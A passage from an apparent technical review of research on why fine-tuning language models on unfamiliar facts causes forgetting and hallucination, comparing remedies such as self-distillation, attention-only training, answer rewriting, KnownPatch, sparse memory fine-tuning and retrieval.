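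Kaplan and colleagues also measured how the model's internal representations changed as it learned 10,000 facts. For each held-out place, they defined drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between its middle-layer representation before fine-tuning and the current one. Drift rose to about 5% during the first epoch, whatever kind of place the model was learning about, presumably because the model was adapting to the question format. It then stayed at that level with identifiers but rose to about 11% with name-like places. Self-distillation, which also prevents most of the forgetting, kept drift near 5% even with name-like places.

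A shift common to the old representations can't explain all of their drift. Under ordinary fine-tuning on name-like places, the similarity between two held-out places changed by about 0.07 on average, compared with about 0.02 under self-distillation. The held-out places also became less similar to the new ones.

### Why overlap should matter

Kaplan and colleagues explain these results with the associative memory introduced earlier, W = Σ u kᵀ, where each fact's subject has a key k and its answer a direction u. For a subject x, the score of a possible answer y is

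s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x

and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Suppose training teaches the memory a new fact with the subject j and the answer a. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score is the probability the memory gave to that answer, minus 1 if the answer is the correct one. One step at learning rate η therefore adds

ΔW = η (u_a − ū) k_jᵀ

to the memory. Here ū is the average of all the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities the memory currently gives them for j.

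The score of answer y for an old subject h then changes by

u_yᵀ ΔW k_h = η · [u_y · (u_a − ū)] · [k_j · k_h]

The first bracket contains only answers and determines how large a change the new fact causes. The second is the overlap between the two keys, which determines how much of that change affects the old fact. If the keys are at right angles, the old fact is unaffected.

Small invented vectors make this concrete. Let Milan's key be (1, 0), and let the answer directions be (1, 0) for Italy and (0, 1) for Greece. The memory gives Milan a score of 3 for Italy and 2 for Greece, so it answers correctly. Now it has to learn that a new place is in Greece, when it currently gives Italy a probability of 0.84 and Greece 0.16. The average answer direction ū is (0.84, 0.16), so u_a − ū is (−0.84, 0.84). One step with η = 1 is just enough to make Greece the memory's first choice for the new place.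 The effect on Milan depends on the new place's key:

| New place | Its key | Overlap with Milan | Milan: score for Italy | Milan: score for Greece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Bergadena | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Loc_fcfb46ee | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 2.76 | 2.24 |

After learning about Bergadena, the memory returns Greece as Milan's country. If it learns the same fact about the identifier instead, it still returns Italy, though by a smaller margin.

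With many new facts, the pushes partly cancel, because each favours its own country. What remains is like the result of a random walk, and its typical size grows with the square root of

S = Σ (k_j · k_h)²

the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and every new one. Kaplan and colleagues derive an approximate rule:

probability of forgetting h ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

The margin m is the right answer's lead over the closest alternative before fine-tuning, d is the number of dimensions of the keys, and g decreases as the quantity in brackets grows. Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts, their overlap with the old one and the learning rate, and decrease with the model's original confidence in the old answer. The last prediction fits the finding that fine-tuning harmed recall of MaybeKnown facts more than recall of HighlyKnown ones.

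### Order but not size

Kaplan and colleagues use the rule only to predict which of two training sets will do more damage, not how many points of accuracy the model will lose. They derive it by assuming that training makes a series of small, independent additions to the original memory, that the answer directions are random, and that every new fact has its own answer, which no old fact shares. In the experiment with a million places, however, thousands of those places have the same country as their answer, as do many real places. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions are idealized.

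Even the ranking seems to hold only between sets of the same size, if the measured cosines are accurate. A million identifiers with an average overlap of 0.45 give an S of at least 200,000 (1,000,000 × 0.45²). Ten thousand name-like places give at most 10,000, because a squared cosine can't exceed 1. By the rule, the identifiers should have done far more damage, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places.

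A likely reason is that much of the 0.45 reflects something all the identifiers share. Because the countries are evenly distributed, pushes through the shared part of the keys would largely cancel, and only the differences between keys would matter. The theory would then need a measure of overlap that excludes the shared part.

Another difficulty is that the derivation holds every key fixed. The representations of real places serve as the keys, and the drift measurements show that these moved visibly when the model learned name-like places. So some of the forgetting may come from changes to the keys, which the formula leaves out.

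### A guesser that recognizes identifiers

The comparison between names and identifiers is weaker evidence against the guessing account than it seems, because a habit of guessing can be selective. One of the TriviaQA models learned to say "I don't know" mainly when a question was unfamiliar. Every identifier starts with "Loc_", so a model could learn to treat questions about identifiers as a separate task and keep recalling facts about real places as before. In that case, the guessing account would also predict little harm from identifiers and a lot from Bergadena, which is hard to tell from a real town.

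The intermediate cases don't show which explanation is right, because replacing a token makes a name both less similar to real places and easier to recognize as odd. The model's wrong answers would be more informative. If it says Milan is in the same country as the new places whose keys are most like Milan's, overlap is probably the cause. If its wrong answers instead follow the overall distribution of countries in the new facts, regardless of which new places Milan resembles, blind guessing is the better explanation.

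Another limit is that these experiments test only well-known facts, for a single relation and in one small model. They show what happens to knowledge the model already had, while the experiments by Kang and colleagues show most clearly what happens when it has none. Both accounts could be right, each for a different kind of hallucination. Becker and colleagues found that a model declined to describe people far less often after training on claims it didn't know than after training on claims it knew. A habit of answering readily explains that difference, but overlap between memories doesn't.

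### Does the model stop attending to the name?

Dang and colleagues propose instead that training on new facts weakens the model's attention to the subject of the question. They measured how strongly the model attended to a person's name just before it wrote the first token of the answer. They averaged this attention over layers 12 to 24 of 28, where it was strongest. As they increased the share of unknown facts about an attribute, attention to the name fell along with accuracy. Attention fell faster when the training data contained no known facts about that attribute. The same pattern appeared with real facts from EntityQuestions.

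Attention weights add up to one, so a model that attends less to the name must attend more to the rest of the question. That could explain why the damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording.

This correlation could arise if some other change damaged both accuracy and attention. To test this, Dang and colleagues added a strong penalty for changing the output of any attention layer, then trained the model on new facts until it answered more than 95% of the training questions correctly or reached ten epochs. With the penalty, the model lost much less accuracy on the attribute with unknown facts and on real questions.

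However, the penalty didn't always work by keeping the model's attention on the name. On real questions and on the other attributes, attention to the name fell further with the penalty than without it, although accuracy on the real questions fell less. When the researchers applied the penalty to a model trained only on known facts, its attention to names also fell by 9%, and its accuracy fell by almost 4%. They explain that training on known facts normally increases attention to names, and that the penalty prevents this increase too.

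The penalty also restrains more than attention. Each attention layer's input includes the output of the feed-forward layers below it, so keeping every attention layer's output the same requires limiting changes to nearly everything below the last attention layer. The benefit may therefore come from reducing the general drift of internal representations, which would fit the overlap explanation equally well.

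Zucchet and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, because attention hardly changed in their model while its recall of the people it had learned about earlier collapsed. Kaplan and colleagues also found, in a larger model, that the loss doesn't require changes to the attention weights. When they trained only the feed-forward layers and froze the rest, accuracy on held-out facts ended at 78%, the same as when they trained everything. The attention pattern could still have changed, because it also depends on the representations that reach each layer.

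The two findings may be compatible, because the experiments make different comparisons. Zucchet and colleagues followed one model through fine-tuning. Dang and colleagues compared models trained on unknown facts with a model trained on known ones, whose attention to names had probably increased. The models with lower attention may therefore have failed to learn to focus on the name, rather than lost an ability they had. The tasks also differed. Zucchet and colleagues used biographies for both pre-training and fine-tuning, so the attention patterns from pre-training still worked. Dang's models learned from biographies and then had to answer questions, which required them to find the name in a new kind of sentence. Measuring attention in Dang's models before and after fine-tuning would show whether it fell.

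### Overlap of subjects, wording and answers

New and old facts can have similar subjects, question wording or answers, and the experiments vary each of these separately.

Kaplan and colleagues varied the subjects and kept the wording fixed. Learning about identifiers did little harm, although the questions matched those about real places in every word except the name. So shared wording isn't enough to cause much damage, at least when the training data also includes known facts in the same format. In the experiments by Dang and colleagues, the subjects were all invented people with the same style of name, and changing the wording made a large difference. Both results make sense if the model looks up a fact using a representation of the whole question, including both subject and wording. If so, teaching the model about Bergadena with differently worded questions should do less harm to its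 answers about Milan when it is asked in the usual form.

The kind of answer made little difference to how much the model forgot. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a million facts, replacing the real countries first with invented names that sounded like countries and then with random labels. When the subjects were name-like places, the model lost 38 points with real countries, 38 with invented ones and 41 with random labels. When the subjects were identifiers, it lost 4 points each time. New facts can therefore damage old ones without sharing any answers with them.

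Answers mattered much more in the experiments by Palit and colleagues, where recall collapsed and recovered only if the new answers formed a separate group. Their result describes how forgetting proceeds during training. Kaplan and colleagues report only the drop from peak accuracy for each combination, which can't show whether accuracy collapsed and then partly recovered.

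## Fine-tuning without the loss of accuracy

The right remedy depends on whether the model is supposed to learn the new facts. A developer who fine-tunes a model to follow instructions usually wants to change only how it answers, and any new facts in the training data are there by accident. The developer then only needs to stop the model from learning them, which is fairly easy. Updating the model's knowledge is harder, because the model has to learn the new facts without losing the old ones.

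### When the new facts are not wanted

The simplest methods are early stopping and deleting the unknown facts before training. Both worked for PaLM 2-S. But deleting the questions a model can't answer also removes the best examples for teaching it to answer "I don't know".

The PaLM 2-S experiments therefore tested keeping the Unknown questions but replacing their answers with "I don't know", using the training set that was half Known and half Unknown. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions at early stopping and 55.6% after 50 epochs, and 61.8% of its answers were correct both times.

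Accuracy on answered questions leaves out the ones the model declined. Multiplying the two percentages gives the shares of all test questions, shown here next to those for the original answers:

| Answers to Unknown training questions | Stage | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Original | 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
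| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Relabelling removed more than half of the wrong answers, but also some correct ones. At early stopping, the relabelled model got about 700 fewer of the 10,481 test questions right. Long training still reduced the number of correct answers, by about 200 compared with 440 without relabelling. The steady 61.8% accuracy doesn't reflect this small loss, which comes from the model declining questions it used to answer correctly.

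The method also requires finding out what the model knows, because Kang and colleagues found that assigning "I don't know" answers to random questions doesn't teach a model to decline unfamiliar ones. Some facts classed as Unknown are stored in the model but hard to retrieve, especially in larger models, and relabelling trains the model to decline questions about those too.

### Training only the attention layers

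A developer can avoid sorting the facts by freezing the part of the model that would learn them. Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on their usual mixture of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts, but updated only some of the weights. The table gives percent accuracy at the end of training.

| Weights trained | Unknown training facts | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
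| Attention layers | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward values | 8.6 | 95.6 | 91.8 |
| Feed-forward keys | 24.2 | 97.7 | 88.3 |
| Whole feed-forward layers | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| All weights | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| All weights, no Unknown facts in the data | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

When only the attention layers were trained, the model learned to answer in the right form and kept nearly all the old facts, but it learned almost none of the new ones. In general, the more new facts a model learned, the more old ones it lost. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the choice of which weights to train matters only because it limits how much the model learns.

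Learning fewer new facts didn't always mean higher accuracy on held-out facts. Each of the four weight matrices in the attention layers was also trained separately. Two of these runs taught the model hardly any new facts, yet accuracy on held-out facts was only 90.1%, lower than when the feed-forward values were trained. Those two runs also had the lowest accuracy on the known training facts, so the model had probably not learned the task as well.

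Attention layers may still be able to store facts despite these results. In this model they have far fewer weights than the feed-forward layers, and they might learn more with a higher learning rate or more epochs. Kaplan and colleagues also contradict themselves about how much to freeze. Of their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, they write that training all the attention weights does not prevent forgetting and that only training a single attention matrix does. Their figures for the small model show the opposite, and they give no freezing results for the larger ones. Anyone who wants to use the method on a larger model should test it first.

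### Training answers that match what the model knows

Freezing works on the model and leaves the data alone. The opposite approach is to rewrite the training answers so that they contain only what the model already knows. This suits instruction data, where one answer may mix familiar and unfamiliar claims and deleting the whole answer would waste most of it. Becker and colleagues compared four ways of doing this on 3,468 prompts from Open Assistant, using Qwen3-4B:

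- **FLAME** replaces the human answer with one the base model wrote itself, on the theory that a model mostly writes what it knows. Prompts that need no factual knowledge, such as requests for a summary, keep the human answer.
- **UNIT-cut**, by Wu, Ni and colleagues, splits the human answer into claims and removes those to which the model gives a low probability.
- **Evidence Rewrite** starts from the model's own answer, like FLAME, but checks each claim against Wikipedia. Another model then writes a new answer from the claims that pass.
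- **Recall Rewrite** starts from the human answer and tests whether the model can recall each claim. Another model then rewrites the answer without the claims that fail, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

Becker and colleagues developed Evidence Rewrite and Recall Rewrite. Recall Rewrite is the most thorough test of the model's knowledge. As in their experiment on the share of known claims, GPT-5 mini writes five questions about each factual claim, and the base model answers each question twice. The claim stays if the answers support it on at least two questions and contradict it on no more than two. The method requires support on two questions because a single question might give away its answer, and it allows two contradictions because a question might be so open that it has several right answers.

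The rule removes true claims if the model doesn't know them. One training answer stated correctly that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of Qwen's replies gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the claim was removed. The rule also removes some claims by mistake. Another answer stated that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596. The questions asked for both the city and the year, and nine of the ten replies had the right year. But replies to three different questions named the wrong city, one more than the rule allows, so the claim was removed. Of the 8,199 claims removed, 19% were not contradicted by any reply.

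The table shows how the fine-tuned models did when they wrote biographies of 500 people.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

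FLAME didn't help, probably because a base model's own answers contain many errors, which training then reinforces. Recall Rewrite looks far better than anything else, especially by FActScore, but much of that score comes from refusals. FActScore is the average share of supported claims per biography, and Becker and colleagues count a refusal as 100% supported, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. The 252 refusals contribute 50.4 of Recall Rewrite's 76.4 points, and the 248 biographies it wrote average about 52. That is still well above the 34 for ordinary training, though the people it wrote about were probably the easier ones.

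Becker and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as a more cautious model rather than a more knowledgeable one. The caution is mostly well placed, since almost all the refusals were about people on whom the ordinary model had made false claims. Unsupported claims fell from roughly 9,000 to 2,000, but half of the supported claims were lost too.

Much of the gain in biographies also seems to depend on the 302 refusals that Recall Rewrite added to the training data. When Becker and colleagues kept only 100 of them, the fine-tuned model refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and 43.9% of its claims were supported, slightly less than with UNIT-cut. UNIT-cut may therefore be the better choice for a developer who wants informative answers. It removed about a third of the unsupported claims and hardly any of the supported ones. On the more varied subjects of WildHalu, Recall Rewrite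 kept a small lead even with fewer refusals, with 82.8% of claims supported compared with 81.2% for UNIT-cut.

Refusals also spread to other requests. Recall Rewrite raised the share of questions about made-up concepts that the model refused from 44% to 66%. However, 29% of all its refusals in that test were to questions with real answers, up from 21%. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions, mostly requests for creative writing. Otherwise, its general abilities were about the same as after ordinary training. The pattern was similar but milder with OLMo 3 7B, another open model, where the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 37% to 47% and refusals rose from 3 to 120.

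The rewriting cost $43.98 in GPT-5 mini fees, or about 1.3 cents per training example. This is cheap for a small dataset, but a million examples would cost about $12,700 at the same rate, and the questions have to be run again on each new base model. Becker and colleagues regard their method more as a diagnostic tool than as a procedure for large datasets. *PRISM* (2026) avoids rewriting by changing the training objective to control how confident fine-tuning makes the model in words that carry facts.

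### Self-distillation

None of these methods helps a developer who wants the model to learn the facts. For that purpose, Kaplan and colleagues use self-distillation, which works as follows:

1. Train the model for one epoch on known facts only, so that it learns the form of the task.
2. Save a frozen copy of this model, called the teacher.
3. Continue training on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for departing from the teacher's predictions.

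The loss has two parts:

L = L_task + λ · L_distill

L_task is the ordinary loss on the training answers. L_distill compares the probabilities of the teacher with those of the model in training, at every token of the training examples:

L_distill = average over tokens of τ² · KL( softmax(z_teacher/τ) ‖ softmax(z/τ) )

Here z stands for the logits, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and τ is a temperature. Kaplan and colleagues set λ to 1 and τ to 0.5. The penalty needs no old training data, because it uses only the examples in the current batch.

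A model can learn a new fact even while a penalty keeps it close to a teacher that hasn't learned the fact, as a simplified calculation shows. With λ and τ both at 1, and ignoring the effect of other examples, the two parts of the loss balance when the model's probabilities are halfway between the teacher's and those of the training answer. Suppose a new place is in Greece, but the teacher gives Italy a probability of 0.84 and Greece 0.16. Ordinary training pushes the probability of Greece towards 1. With the penalty, Greece settles at (1 + 0.16)/2 = 0.58 and Italy at 0.42. At a τ of 0.5, Greece would settle at about 0.64.

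Greece becomes the model's most probable answer either way, so a test that checks only the most probable answer would count the fact as learned. But the model gives Greece a much lower probability than it does after ordinary training, and randomly sampled answers would often be Italy. Kaplan and colleagues don't report how probable the new answers became, which would be useful to know before relying on the method to update a model.

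By their measure, the method works very well. In Qwen 2.5-1.5B, accuracy on held-out facts ended at 90.8%, about two points below its peak, whereas it fell 15 points under ordinary training. The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary training. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, accuracy on held-out facts ended at about 95%, close to what they reached without any new facts. The method helped even more with MaybeKnown facts, on which the small model's accuracy ended at 58% instead of 43%. It didn't help with WeaklyKnown facts, but the model had seldom answered those correctly to begin with.

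When the researchers used the original model as the teacher, before it had learned the form of the task, training was slower and the model kept fewer old facts than with any other teacher. Teachers saved after more than one epoch also protected old facts less well than those saved after one epoch, presumably because they had already forgotten some of them. A weaker penalty let the model forget more, and a stronger one made it learn new facts later.

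### Why restraining the weights works less well

A more familiar way to prevent forgetting is to limit how far training can move the weights. Kaplan and colleagues tried four such methods on the same facts. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero. An L2 penalty pulls them towards their values in a saved copy. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does the same but pulls harder on weights that seem important for old knowledge. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The table shows percent accuracy for the best setting of each method.

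| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| L2 penalty | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| EWC | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |

A much stronger EWC penalty raised accuracy on held-out facts to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts. EWC was at some disadvantage here, because it should measure each weight's importance on the old training data. Qwen's pre-training data isn't public, so the researchers used a sample of known facts instead.

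Their theory of overlapping memories offers an explanation. The size of the change a new fact makes to the memory doesn't depend on the key of any old subject. A penalty on the size of weight changes therefore penalises learning about Bergadena and learning about Loc_fcfb46ee equally, although only learning about Bergadena is likely to damage what the model knows about Milan. Self-distillation penalises changes in the scores of possible answers, where the damage appears. Because the model represents Milan much like the new places, keeping its predictions about those places steady should also keep its predictions about Milan steady.

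An experiment with 10,000 invented places supports part of this account. Kaplan and colleagues applied the penalty to only 76 tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of about 150,000. Accuracy on real places fell by about 3 points when these were the teacher's 76 most probable tokens, and by about 10 when they were random, the same as with no penalty. So the protection comes from preserving the model's ranking of the plausible answers. The experiment doesn't show that overlap between subjects is the reason, since preserving the plausible alternatives could also counteract a general tendency to give the new answers to any question.

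Marek and colleagues, who nearly eliminated forgetting by replaying text the model had generated itself, also penalised changes in its predictions. The two methods apply the penalty in different places, and a developer could combine them.

### A test on ordinary instruction data

Few people fine-tune a model on questions with one-word answers, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca examples for five epochs, without sorting the examples by what the model knew. They tested it on 229 questions about facts that the original model knew well. To measure the quality of its responses, they had a larger model compare its responses to 200 instructions with reference answers.

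| Training | Responses preferred to the reference (epoch 4) | Accuracy on known facts (epoch 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Both remedies seem to work here too. Training only the attention layers preserved the most facts but improved the responses least, as expected from a method that limits learning.

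However, the differences are small for a test of this size. One question is worth 0.4 points, so self-distillation ended 13 questions ahead of ordinary fine-tuning, which ended only about six below the original model. Kaplan and colleagues describe the loss under ordinary fine-tuning as 7.4 points because they measure it from 86.9%, the highest accuracy in any of the runs. The quality scores are also noisy. The untrained model scored between 37.8% and 39.8% in three evaluations, so self-distillation's lead over ordinary fine-tuning could be due to chance.

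Ordinary fine-tuning reached that peak of 86.9% after three epochs. A developer who had stopped there would have kept at least as many facts as with either remedy. Accuracy then fell to 80.3% in the fourth epoch, which produced the best responses, so the best time to stop depends on whether the developer prioritizes accuracy or response quality. The experiment also does not show how many new facts the models learned from Alpaca. It is evidence that self-distillation protects old knowledge in ordinary instruction tuning, but the evidence that it does so while the model learns new facts still comes from short questions.

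### Changing the order of the facts

Another option is to change only the order of the training data, leaving the loss and the weights alone. *KnownPatch*, proposed in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, puts some known facts at the end. Dang and colleagues had found that training on known facts increases a model's attention to the name in a question, and they hoped that ending with such facts would restore what the new facts had disrupted.

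They tested it under harsh conditions. They first trained the model only on facts it didn't know, covering all four attributes of their invented people, and then on known facts, which made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the data. For comparison, they trained one model on the same facts in random order and another entirely on known facts. With 20% known facts at the end, accuracy on held-out people came close to that of the model trained only on known facts, and accuracy on real questions was slightly higher. Even 5% known facts at the end gave much better results than the shuffled data.

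The shuffled control makes this result persuasive. Both models saw exactly the same examples, so the benefit must come from the order. Accuracy also recovered on an attribute that the final known facts left out, so the model was not simply relearning one kind of answer. This fits the recovery test by Zheng and colleagues, in which a little retraining on some old facts brought back others. In both cases the old facts must still have been in the model.

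Dang and colleagues don't say whether the model retained the new facts. A final round of training on known facts might make the new ones inaccessible, just as training on the new facts had done to the old ones. KnownPatch repairs old knowledge, but until someone tests the model on both old and new facts, it's unclear whether it counts as a method for adding new knowledge.

Li and colleagues also rely on order, but start with facts the model partly knows. After training on MaybeKnown facts, they classify all the facts again and train on everything that is now MaybeKnown, including facts that were previously WeaklyKnown or Unknown. To limit forgetting, they mix in some HighlyKnown facts, at a ratio of 0.2. By their count, the second stage increased the knowledge gained by 24%. But this method adds few Unknown facts to the training set. In Qwen2-7B, only 1,932 of 71,855 had become MaybeKnown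 after the first stage, and some of these changes were noise. A truly new fact, such as the result of last week's election, would probably never be included.

### Writing new facts into separate slots

If new facts damage old ones because they share weights, a model could store the new facts in weights that the old ones rarely use. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) introduced a method based on this idea, sparse memory fine-tuning, in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. It requires a model with a memory layer, a large table of keys and values that replaces one of the feed-forward layers. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, the table has a million slots, and each token reads only 32 of them in each of four parallel lookups.

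Training every slot that a new fact reads still caused severe forgetting, because some of those slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The researchers therefore score each slot by how specific it is to the new text:

score(i) = [c(i) / Σ c] · log[ (|B| + 1) / (n_i + 1) ]

The first factor is slot i's share of all reads in the current batch. In the second factor, |B| is the number of background batches of ordinary text, here 1,000, and n_i is the number of those batches that use the slot. Suppose two slots each account for 1% of the reads in the current batch. If 900 background batches use one slot and only four use the other, their scores are about 0.001 and 0.053, a difference of some 50 times. Training then changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores.

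Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 facts from TriviaQA one at a time, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact. They measured forgetting on Natural Questions, another set of general-knowledge questions, scoring each answer by the words it shared with the correct one. Full fine-tuning cut the score by 89% and LoRA by 71%. Sparse memory fine-tuning cut it by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well.

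These losses are relative, and the test is especially harsh because every step trains on just one fact, so they can't be compared with the 15 points that Kaplan and colleagues measured. The methods used different optimizers, whichever worked best for each, but Lin and colleagues report that sparse training still caused less forgetting when all the methods used the same one.

The main obstacle is that ordinary models have no memory layers. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced three feed-forward layers of Qwen 2.5-0.5B with memory layers and trained these on general conversations until the model worked again. It then learned TriviaQA questions with less forgetting than under full fine-tuning. But the original layers may have held facts, and a measure of forgetting that starts after the replacement would miss the loss of those facts.

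*Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) later found a clearer trade-off between learning and forgetting on medical exam questions. Sparse training raised the exam score by 2.5 points and changed two measures of forgetting by no more than about a point. LoRA and full fine-tuning raised the score more but also caused more forgetting. In a small converted model, then, sparse training may cause less forgetting partly because the model learns less.

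### Leaving the weights alone

A developer can also keep new facts out of the weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. Because the weights don't change, the model doesn't forget facts, and a developer can correct a fact by editing a document. Becker and colleagues consider retrieval and continued pre-training better suited than supervised fine-tuning to adding knowledge. But continued pre-training changes the weights, and Dang and colleagues found that it can do as much damage as fine-tuning.

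Retrieval also has drawbacks. Goyal and colleagues point out that it slows down each answer and depends on the search system finding the right document. The model can also misread or misapply an unfamiliar document. And it can't use a fact in a document to reason about something else unless the search retrieves it, which matters if the model is supposed to absorb a whole field. Retrieval still seems the obvious choice for a list of changing prices or officeholders. Kaplan and colleagues did not compare it with self-distillation, so we can't tell from their results when fine-tuning would be worth the extra effort.

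### Do these methods reduce priming?

Sun and colleagues tested whether stepping-stone rewriting and ignore-top-k reduce priming. The studies of self-distillation, attention-only training, KnownPatch and Recall Rewrite instead measured accuracy or whether claims were supported, so it is unknown whether these methods also reduce priming. There is some indirect evidence that retrieval does, because Sun and colleagues found much less priming when they put a text in the prompt than when they trained on it.

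Attention-only training would probably reduce priming, because a model that doesn't learn a new answer has less to spread to unrelated contexts. The effect of self-distillation is harder to predict. It keeps the model close to its earlier predictions, which should help, but its penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which barely grows when a rare word becomes many times more probable but stays rare. The version that covers only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens would leave out such a word unless it were among them. That version protected old facts about as well as the full penalty did, so a model could keep nearly all its correct answers and still show strong priming. Measuring the priming score in the models that Kaplan and colleagues trained would settle the question without any new training.
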